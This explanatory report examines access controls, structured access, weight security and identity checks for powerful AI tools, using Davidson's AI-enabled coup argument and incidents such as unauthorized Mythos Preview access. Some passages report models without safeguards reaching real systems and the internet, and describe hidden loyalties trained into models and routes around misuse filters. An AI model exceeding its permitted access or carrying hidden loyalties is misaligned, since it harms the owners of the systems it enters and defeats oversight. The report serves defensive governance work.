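# Access controls and multi-party authorization for powerful AI tools

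## Who can direct a powerful AI tool, and who might abuse that position

Access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use a system and what each user may do with it. Multi-party authorization is a stricter rule that allows the most dangerous actions only if several designated people approve them. Banks use both for large transfers, and armed forces do so for nuclear weapons. Some AI companies and researchers now want to apply them to AI systems whose misuse could harm a whole country.

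A powerful AI tool is an AI system with expert or better ability in a field such as hacking or biology that acts on the instructions of whoever operates it. It will find a flaw in a hospital's software whether the operator is a hospital technician who wants to repair it or a criminal who wants to break in. An early example is Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that in 2026 the AI company Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

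### A tool that does not refuse

The developer, the company or project that trains a model and usually runs it, can train the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave in *Claude’s Constitution*. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, points out, this document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

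If every model reliably behaved like that, it would matter much less who directed it. But Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from the document, which covers only its general-access models; some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. Developers also keep models without refusals for their own research. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of research models that it trains not to refuse "even if the request would lead to unsafe answers". An unrestricted model is a version of a model whose refusals and misuse filters have been removed or switched off.

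A deeper problem with relying on refusals is that the developer can remove them through further training. A political constitution limits the ruler in order to protect the ruled, and a contributor to Lawfare observes that Anthropic's constitution for its models does not set out to do this. Anthropic wrote the document, trains its models on it and expects to revise it.

A tool acts on instructions rather than for itself, and the more faithfully it carries them out, the more it matters who is allowed to give them. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns a different problem, in which systems acquire aims of their own and pursue them against everyone's wishes.

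### From the prompt down to the weights

People can direct a model at several points, and control at a lower point usually overrides control at a higher one.

The top layer of control is the prompt, the text that a user types. An account ties each request to a customer and determines which models that customer can use and how heavily. Separate programs called misuse filters screen requests and answers, and the developer's staff decide how strict the filters are and who gets an exemption. A business that builds a product on the model can also give it standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and the end user often never sees. These instructions might tell the model to treat every request as part of an authorized security test. Anthropic accordingly distinguishes three sources of instructions for Claude: the company itself, the businesses that build on its programming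 interface, and the end users.

The next layer down is the server, the computer on which the model runs. A server administrator may be able to send requests to the model by a route that bypasses its filters. The lowest layer is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer, and can also train it further. Davidson and colleagues point out that any such fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against the developer's rules. Technical staff routinely fine-tune models for research, so the activity does not look suspicious in itself.

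Authority over computing power can also give someone an advantage. A model often does better when it gets more computation per question. With more computation, the score of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80%. An executive who can direct chips to a private project therefore has, in effect, a stronger tool than colleagues who use the same model.

### Terms for the safeguards

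Authentication establishes who someone is, for example through a password or a passport check. Authorization determines what that person may do, such as when a rule allows only the security team to run a vulnerability-finding model. The people with the most power to abuse a tool are usually who they claim to be, so authentication alone will not stop them. For example, a chief executive could log in under their own name and misuse the tool.

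Two older principles of computer security guide decisions about authorization. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access the job requires, and only while the job lasts. Under separation of duties, an organization divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who writes a change to the misuse filter cannot also approve it.

A safeguard can prevent misuse, detect it, or attribute it to a person. Suppose an engineer tries to switch off a filter. Requiring a colleague's approval before the server accepts the change prevents the misuse. An alarm that sounds when the server accepts the change detects it, and a record linking the change to the engineer's personal security key attributes it. An organization may detect misuse but be unable to attribute it, for example when ten administrators share one password and all deny having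 used it.

Detection and attribution work only if someone receives the alarm and is able and willing to act on it. That is reasonable to expect when the culprit is a junior employee. The threat of later punishment is a much weaker deterrent when the culprit runs the company or expects to control the courts soon.

### The argument that a few people could seize power

The most developed case for worrying that people who direct powerful AI might abuse it is a report by Davidson and colleagues, which the research organization Forethought published in April 2025. The report covers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for taking control of a state, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to misuse such AI. They don't say how many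 of these people would want to.

The argument begins with the observation that seizing and holding power has always required the cooperation of many people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and a workforce, and any of them can refuse. One of the report's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. (The next official in line did dismiss him. Refusal buys time and publicity, and it does not always win.)

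In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a tenth of an army can prevail over a majority that preferred the old government. He describes a military coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture the radio station and announce their victory, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each general concludes that the others support the coup.

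So the premise is too strong if it means that a coup needs many active supporters, though a coup does still need many people not to resist. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which discontent after a military coup spread so widely that the regime handed power back to a more democratic one. The weaker premise is little reassurance, however, because if a tenth of the forces is enough for a coup, AI has to replace only that tenth, provided the rest stay passive.

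The next premise is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a plotter now needs, and that leaders could make the replacements loyal to themselves. Davidson and colleagues support the first half with a calculation for 2030. They use a forecast that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 10<sup>8</sup> H100s (a leading AI chip when they wrote). Each H100 can perform 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and is assumed to be busy 40% of the time, which gives a total of a little under 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker.

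The range spans a factor of ten thousand, which is one reason for caution. More importantly, the calculation only estimates how many copies could run if the software existed. It is not evidence that a copy could run a ministry, and the authors accept that robots able to match humans at all physical tasks would take significant further progress. Expert forecasts give little help. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the problem for people choosing careers, cites a survey in which AI researchers put a 50% chance on the automation of all human tasks by 2047. For the automation of all human occupations, respondents to the same survey put a 50% chance on 2116.

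Institutions would also have to accept the AI replacements. As 80,000 Hours notes, having very good AI does not automatically give anyone control of an army or a government, and those who hold power now will fight to keep it. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make military systems obey both the law and their commanders, but they worry that, in a hurry, nobody will specify which takes priority. They imagine a military training robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

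These doubts apply most strongly to the idea of an entire state run by machines, and much less to smaller abuses. Breaking into a rival's computers has so far required a few skilled specialists who were willing to do it and keep quiet. Replacing them with AI is far easier than replacing an army, and Claude Mythos could already find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

The last premise is that a few people could have sole access to such capabilities. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink, because the cost of frontier training keeps rising and because a government might merge the projects for security. They also expect AI to speed up AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, in which case a project a few months ahead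 would have an enormous advantage. Inside a project, a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. Once AI does the research, the employees who might have noticed abuse are no longer involved. An executive could have the AI workforce build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, which outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to detect.

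Competition is the obvious check on exclusive access. The report's notes say that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so poorer groups can often copy a frontier model one or two years later. They also say that more than twenty organizations have developed the most expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. 80,000 Hours adds that the feedback loop in AI research may never start, or may fade and let competitors catch up. Whether access stays exclusive therefore depends largely on how fast the leader pulls ahead, and nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

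Exclusive access to a powerful AI tool is not enough to establish that catastrophe would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that one must also explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available mechanisms of correction fail. It also cautions that wide access is not automatically safe. Davidson and his co-authors agree, since they would not publish military or hacking capabilities for everyone to use.

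An access control that shuts out criminals, foreign spies and ordinary employees, but not the person at the top, leaves that person with a capability nobody else has. It reduces the danger from the people it excludes, but makes the last premise of the argument more likely to be true. The number of people a safeguard keeps out is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects against abuse.

### Insiders and captured safeguards

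An insider is a person with authorized access who misuses it, whether a contractor with a temporary login or the chief executive. A thief who uses an employee's stolen password is not an insider, although the two can look identical in a log unless authentication is strong. Davidson and colleagues regard the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk when it comes to hidden loyalties, and they want developers to build security that holds even against senior executives. Corporate security teams tend to assume that an insider is fairly junior and that management will catch them.

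Abuse can also come from the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists three possible sources of a power grab with automated military forces: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the forces, and politicians already in office. Even without a login at any AI company, a politician in office has authority over the people who have one.

State capture of a safeguard means that a government, or a faction within it, takes control of the safeguard and uses it for its own ends rather than the safeguard's lawful purpose. (Political scientists more often use the phrase for private interests that control a state's decisions.) A government could, for example, use an identity check meant to keep terrorists away from a hacking model to block security consultants who work for the opposition. A panel that must approve dangerous uses offers little protection if one politician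 can choose all its members.

Lawful oversight can look like abuse from outside. A government may have good reason to inspect a dangerous model, obtain a suspect's records or halt a release. The two differ partly in purpose. Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt rules for their own use of AI. They also propose that government AI should serve the public and the institution's official role, and never the private or political benefit of individuals or parties. A quick check is whether the officials would still give the order if the parties changed places.

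An order can be legal and still be an abuse of power. In what Davidson calls an executive coup, a head of state who came to office legitimately fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step. His clearest example is Venezuela. He also told AXRP that current US law might well permit the armed forces to program robot soldiers to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions. A more informative test than legality is whether anybody outside the government's control could have examined the order and refused it. Oversight is hard to turn into capture when such a body can actually refuse, but if it has no real power to do so, a valid warrant is little evidence that the order was legitimate.

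### Four test orders

In June 1972, police arrested five men inside the US Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. The people behind the burglary needed a team willing to break in, and the team got caught. The modern equivalent would be an order to use an unrestricted vulnerability-finding model against an opposition party's computers. This would plainly be an abuse, and it would require neither superhuman strategy nor a robot army.

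Such abuse is also hard to recognize from the technical work alone. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the early steps of an attack and of an honest security check are much the same. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues doubt that developers can easily train a model to help with one and not the other. The opposition party might have hired a firm to run the same search. The cases differ in who gave the order, with whose permission, and what happens to the findings.

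The target and the model stay the same in all four versions of the order. Only the person behind it changes.

- **(a) An employee of an approved customer.** The customer is a security firm with a legitimate account and the developer's permission to use the unrestricted model. The employee controls the prompt and perhaps the standing instructions, and can claim that the party has asked for a test. The employee has no authority over the developer's filters, servers or records.
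- **(b) An engineer at the developer.** The engineer may be able to reach the server, fine-tune a model or copy the weights, and can pass the work off as research. Managers and colleagues still have the power to stop the engineer, if they notice.
- **(c) The developer's chief executive.** The chief executive may have no technical access at all and need none, because subordinates have it. This person can grant exemptions, rewrite the rules, reassign whoever objects and decide who reads the logs.
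- **(d) A government with legal powers over the developer.** Officials direct the company to run the search or to hand over the means of running it. They can say that the party is under foreign influence, and they may be able to punish a refusal.

A safeguard may work well against (a) and be useless against (c). For each order, it matters whether the safeguard would prevent, detect or attribute the intrusion, and how many people free to refuse would have to cooperate before the model started work.

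## Structured access: keeping the model on the developer's servers

Under structured access, people use a model through a service that the developer controls, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can then refuse access to anyone, which it can no longer do once it publishes the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and argued for it. Its main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model that approved users could query over the internet but not download.

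He starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy the file of weights and pass it on, or they can run the model to get work done. A cloud service lets them run the model without letting them copy it, much as a keycard opens some rooms of a building but not others.

Most earlier debate had been about which information to publish. Shevlane thinks that withholding some of it cannot separate good uses from bad ones, and he cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. The researchers worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, and the others got no text. A developer also cannot take back information after publishing it.

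Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to offer diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model, or building their own version, to get around the use controls.

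A developer could in principle build both into software that runs on the customer's computer. Researchers have tried encrypting weights, for instance, and making a model so sensitive to changes that retraining ruins it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle, because the developer cannot watch what happens on someone else's machine.

### One request, from login to answer

If an employee of a security firm asks a model to look for flaws in a client's mail server, the developer has several chances to intervene before and after the model answers.

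The developer can refuse an account at login or limit it to certain models, for example through a programme for approved users. It doesn't need to train a separate model for each group. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post in which the security blog ai.rud.is interprets that document, states that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited users.

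The developer can also cap the number of requests an account sends. This slows a large attack and makes it harder to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

If the firm uses a product that another business built on the model, the developer receives that business's standing instructions along with the request. Shevlane describes a chatbot restricted to mathematics, whose instructions include a sample refusal of a question about a US election. The developer could therefore notice if the business dropped the restriction.

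A misuse filter then screens the request, and the service can pass it on, block it or flag it for staff. It could also send a doubtful request to a weaker model, which would still give an innocent user some help while limiting what a malicious user gets. The model itself may refuse, and another filter can check the answer before the user sees it.

After each request, the developer can keep a record of it. A single request often looks harmless, and Anthropic reports that it caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that, for customers who want nothing kept, Anthropic has introduced a system that combines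 automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention.

That arrangement has a drawback, because stored records let a developer investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the records were made. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes one such investigation. Anthropic searched about 481 million past transcripts and identified four security tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

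The developer can also revoke access. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans show that Anthropic does revoke access, but the share of misuse it catches is unknown because nobody can count the accounts it missed. A later Anthropic threat report (2026), covering December 2025 to August 2026, mentions no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that the filters work well or that some misuse escaped notice.

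All these controls apply only to requests that take the expected route. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a route that bypassed the filters for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. For about 50,000 people with this access, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the record of what those filters would have flagged.

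The transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about those months, but Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely.

### Keeping the weights secret

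None of these controls affect someone who has a copy of the weights. The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how developers could protect model weights, and notes that stolen weights are cheap to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a similar model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

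| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
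| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels do not protect against insiders until SL3, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Even at SL3, the typical insider is a disgruntled employee, not the chief executive.

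Limiting how fast a server can send out data can give the security team time to notice that someone is copying the model's weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and at one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes more than eleven days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than the low tens.

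The levels are based on expert judgment rather than tests, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now exists.

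Developers do not usually announce which security level (SL) they have reached. Lisa Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but she stressed that this was her own estimate.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as summarized by ai.rud.is, claims protection against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, which Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop. The report lists ten protections for the model weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people before anyone gets access. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the protections are.

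The company has since tightened some of them. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that it now gives fewer people standing access to systems that hold weights and blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they reached sales, personnel and IT data. According to Anthropic, they did not reach the weights. If so, an inner layer of security held after an outer one failed, although the researchers may not have been trying to reach the weights.

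According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current safety policy recommends that the industry go further and adopt SL4 and protection against insiders "up to and including the CEO". But Anthropic also says in the policy that it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. Competition explains some of this reluctance, since strict security slows research only at the developers that adopt it.

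### When an equal model is free to download

Restricting access to a model is useful only while open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are less capable. If anyone could download an equally capable model, even perfect security for the restricted model's weights would be of little use.

The trend that Davidson and colleagues cite gives a rough idea of how long other groups need to catch up. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a group with a third of the leader's computing power can match today's model in one year. A group with half needs less than eight months, and a group with a tenth needs about 2.1 years, because 3<sup>2.1</sup> is about 10. If any of these groups publishes its weights, anyone with enough computing power to run them can get the capability despite the restriction.

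This calculation assumes that followers learn the same training techniques as the leader, which they may do quickly. A later RAND report points out that such know-how can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which makes it harder to protect than the weights.

Followers can also train on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. One of Anthropic's defences is to replace some of the text its models produce between steps of a task with shorter paraphrases. In its tests, this clearly reduced what a copied model gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company does not yet consider the defence highly robust against people who try to bypass it.

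Some people think the lag has already vanished for certain models. A post on ai.rud.is describes GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, as equal in capability to the invitation-only Mythos 5, but this is a practitioner's opinion and the post gives no test results. A general comparison would not settle the matter, since an open model could match a restricted one at writing software and still be much worse at breaking into it.

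Even a short delay before an equally capable model becomes public can be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. A three-month head start may be enough for Mozilla to send out the fixes, but a hospital that updates its software once a year will still be exposed when the public model arrives. The developer has to restrict access again for each more capable model to give defenders time for repairs.

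A long lag before open-weight models catch up with closed ones helps defenders, but it also raises the risk of abuse by the developer's own leadership, because it extends the chief executive's exclusive access. Anthropic has called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Such testing might delay a dangerous open-weight model and lengthen the lag, which would have both effects.

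### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure of structured access for a powerful AI tool occurred in April 2026. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that only selected partners could use. About 40 partners had access, including Microsoft, Apple and Google (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

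A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the breach two weeks later, and the group proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's credentials with information from an earlier data leak at another AI company. The group reportedly also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

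The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* suggests that the group chose such tasks to avoid attention. A misuse filter looks for harmful content, so it would have found nothing to flag in a request for a website. The login system has to check separately whether the user is authorized.

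Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and told CBS News that it had found no compromise of its own (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Its August Risk Report describes what appears to be the same case in more detail. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. An outsider alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

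Anthropic had carefully chosen the companies that could use Mythos, but the workers who help train and grade models could also reach it, through a separate route with weaker safeguards.

The approved companies might also have leaked access eventually. David Lindner, a corporate security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at these firms probably had access and that a leak was inevitable. Even a small risk per person can make a leak likely. If 2,000 people each have an independent one in a thousand chance of letting someone else in, the probability of at least one leak is about 86%. Lindner also claimed that China must already have gained access, but he inferred this from the forum group's success alone.

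Structured access did limit the damage. The group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. If the group had copied the weights, Anthropic would have had no access to revoke.

### Letting outside evaluators in

Keeping model weights private also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. Independent evaluators often need more access than customers get. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, proposes common terms for different levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access exposes its internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between.

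RUSI wants evaluators to have only the access they need, for a limited time, but insists that security concerns must not block safety-critical evaluations. Shevlane suggests one way to meet both aims in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. Researchers could send their analysis code to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results, so the weights would never leave the developer's servers.

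Testing what a model can do in an attacker's hands is dangerous because it often requires switching off the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models without their cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup gave them internet access. Anthropic now requires evaluators who test such models before release to use sealed environments without internet access by default, and to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. These rules are sensible, but they also show that outside evaluators depend, awkwardly, on the developer they are examining to set the terms of their access.

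### The gatekeeper and the four test orders

Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and replies that open publication spreads power less widely than people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others use it. People who already have power also often benefit most from a new tool. For example, freely available AI for monitoring workers would help bosses monitor their employees, who could hardly use it to monitor their bosses.

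This is a good reply to the claim that publication equalizes power, but it does not show that developers will use their own power well. Shevlane accepts that structured access needs a wider governance framework, and suggests that governments could set the rules or developers could hand access decisions to a neutral third party. In April 2026, Anthropic itself still decided who could use Mythos.

In order (a), the developer has already given the security firm access to the unrestricted model, and nobody at the developer has to agree before the model starts work, so structured access is unlikely to prevent the first request against the opposition party. Detection is more promising, because if the developer keeps records, its staff may notice a target that does not fit the firm's usual business and suspend the account. The records will identify the firm, but they will identify the employee only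 if each person has a separate login.

Securing the weights matters much more than login checks and quotas against the engineer in order (b). SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee, but a developer still at SL2 has not planned for one. Once the engineer has copied the weights elsewhere, the developer can no longer observe or prevent the use of that copy.

Structured access alone offers no protection against the chief executive in order (c), because the chief executive controls the service. One willing subordinate may be enough to carry out the order.

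In order (d), structured access forces a government without its own copy of the model to ask the developer, which can refuse. If the weights were published, the government would not need to ask. Shevlane suggests that developers could deny access to governments that want AI for political repression, but this works only if the developer is free to refuse. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate domestically. A government that can compel or break into a single company can get the tool without accepting the limits the company places on its customers.

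## Identity checks on users of the most capable models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can turn customers away, but it has to know which ones to turn away. It often can't tell from their requests, because a legitimate security test starts out much like an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each run a program that gives security workers who verify their identity access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

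Both schemes resemble banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a business verifies a customer's identity and intentions before serving them, then watches for signs that this information was false. Banks have done this for decades, so their record gives some idea of what AI developers can expect.

### KYC checks in banking

Most countries require banks to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, mainly to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. The bank first identifies the customer, using a passport or similar document if the customer is a person. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through a chain of other companies.

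The bank then assesses the risk. A local bakery gets a light check, while a new trading company with an owner abroad and no website gets a thorough one. Once the account is open, the bank compares payments with what the customer told it to expect. If the bakery suddenly receives two million euros from a shipping firm, staff investigate. If they can't explain the payment, they report it to a government office that collects such reports from all banks, and they must not warn the customer.

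Criminals get around these checks with front companies and borrowed identities. A front company has real registration papers and a director who may know little about its business. A criminal may also pay someone with a clean record to open an account. The documents are genuine in both cases, so examining them more closely doesn't help.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it is to get a front company. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for the identity documents that international standards require, and in about a fifth it asked for none. At the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers between 2007 and 2015. Many of these customers were shell companies,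 and the bank later said it expected a significant part of the payments to be suspicious.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize about 0.2% of the money that criminals launder through the financial system. This is a poor result, but it only partly measures know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because it also depends on the work of police and courts and leaves out crimes that the checks deterred. KYC is easier to defend as a way of attributing crimes than of preventing them, because even when a bank fails to stop a crime, its record of who opened the account gives investigators somewhere to start.

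AI developers have less time to notice a bad customer than banks do. A money launderer usually has to keep moving money, and each payment gives the bank another chance to catch them, but someone who wants to break into one party's mail server may need the model for only an afternoon.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a few partner organizations. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak.

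An individual applicant shows a government identity document and goes through know-your-customer (KYC) checks run by Persona, an identity-verification company. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the health of the applicant's device.

This identity proofing connects a real person to an account, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking over the account later. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device they plug into a computer or tap on a phone. The rule took effect on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply.

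Nobody can copy the secret stored on the security key, so someone who steals a password can't log in without the key. A login credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't satisfy the requirement. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the requirement for a member who has lost a key, so an impostor can't talk them into doing so. A member with a recovery key has to wait 48 hours to regain the account.

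The group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly reused a contractor's login, which such a key would have made much harder. The key doesn't help if the contractor lends it out or types in requests for someone else.

OpenAI found a technical problem in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. It has not said how many accounts there were, or whether any belonged to people it should have rejected.

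Daybreak has two tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the misuse filters around GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but the model itself still refused many requests. Red gave access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests.

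OpenAI compared the models on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing Sol's filters made little difference because its training already prevented it from completing almost all of these requests.

OpenAI has since become stricter with its newer models. GPT‑6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members. Even organizations that already have Red access need separate approval to use GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

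OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different check for organizations. Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. After approval, an administrator must still switch on access for particular employees or projects. Red organizations must also use single sign-on, which means employees log in through their employer's central account system. The employer can then end a dismissed employee's access by closing one account.

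Members may use Daybreak only for their own organization's security work and may not pass access on to customers. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI generally allows for GPT‑6 Cyber only with an additional safety system.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first offered Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for about 40 selected partners. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, let vetted security workers use Anthropic's less capable models with fewer restrictions. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic added Mythos to this scheme and divided the scheme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes these tiers.

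| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests (break-ins that the system's owner has authorized), writing attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
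| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence of competence, and the evidence depends on the applicant. A company with its own team of testers must show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, give some evidence of the team's skill and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

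A professional testing firm can qualify with one credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent work. Anthropic says meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

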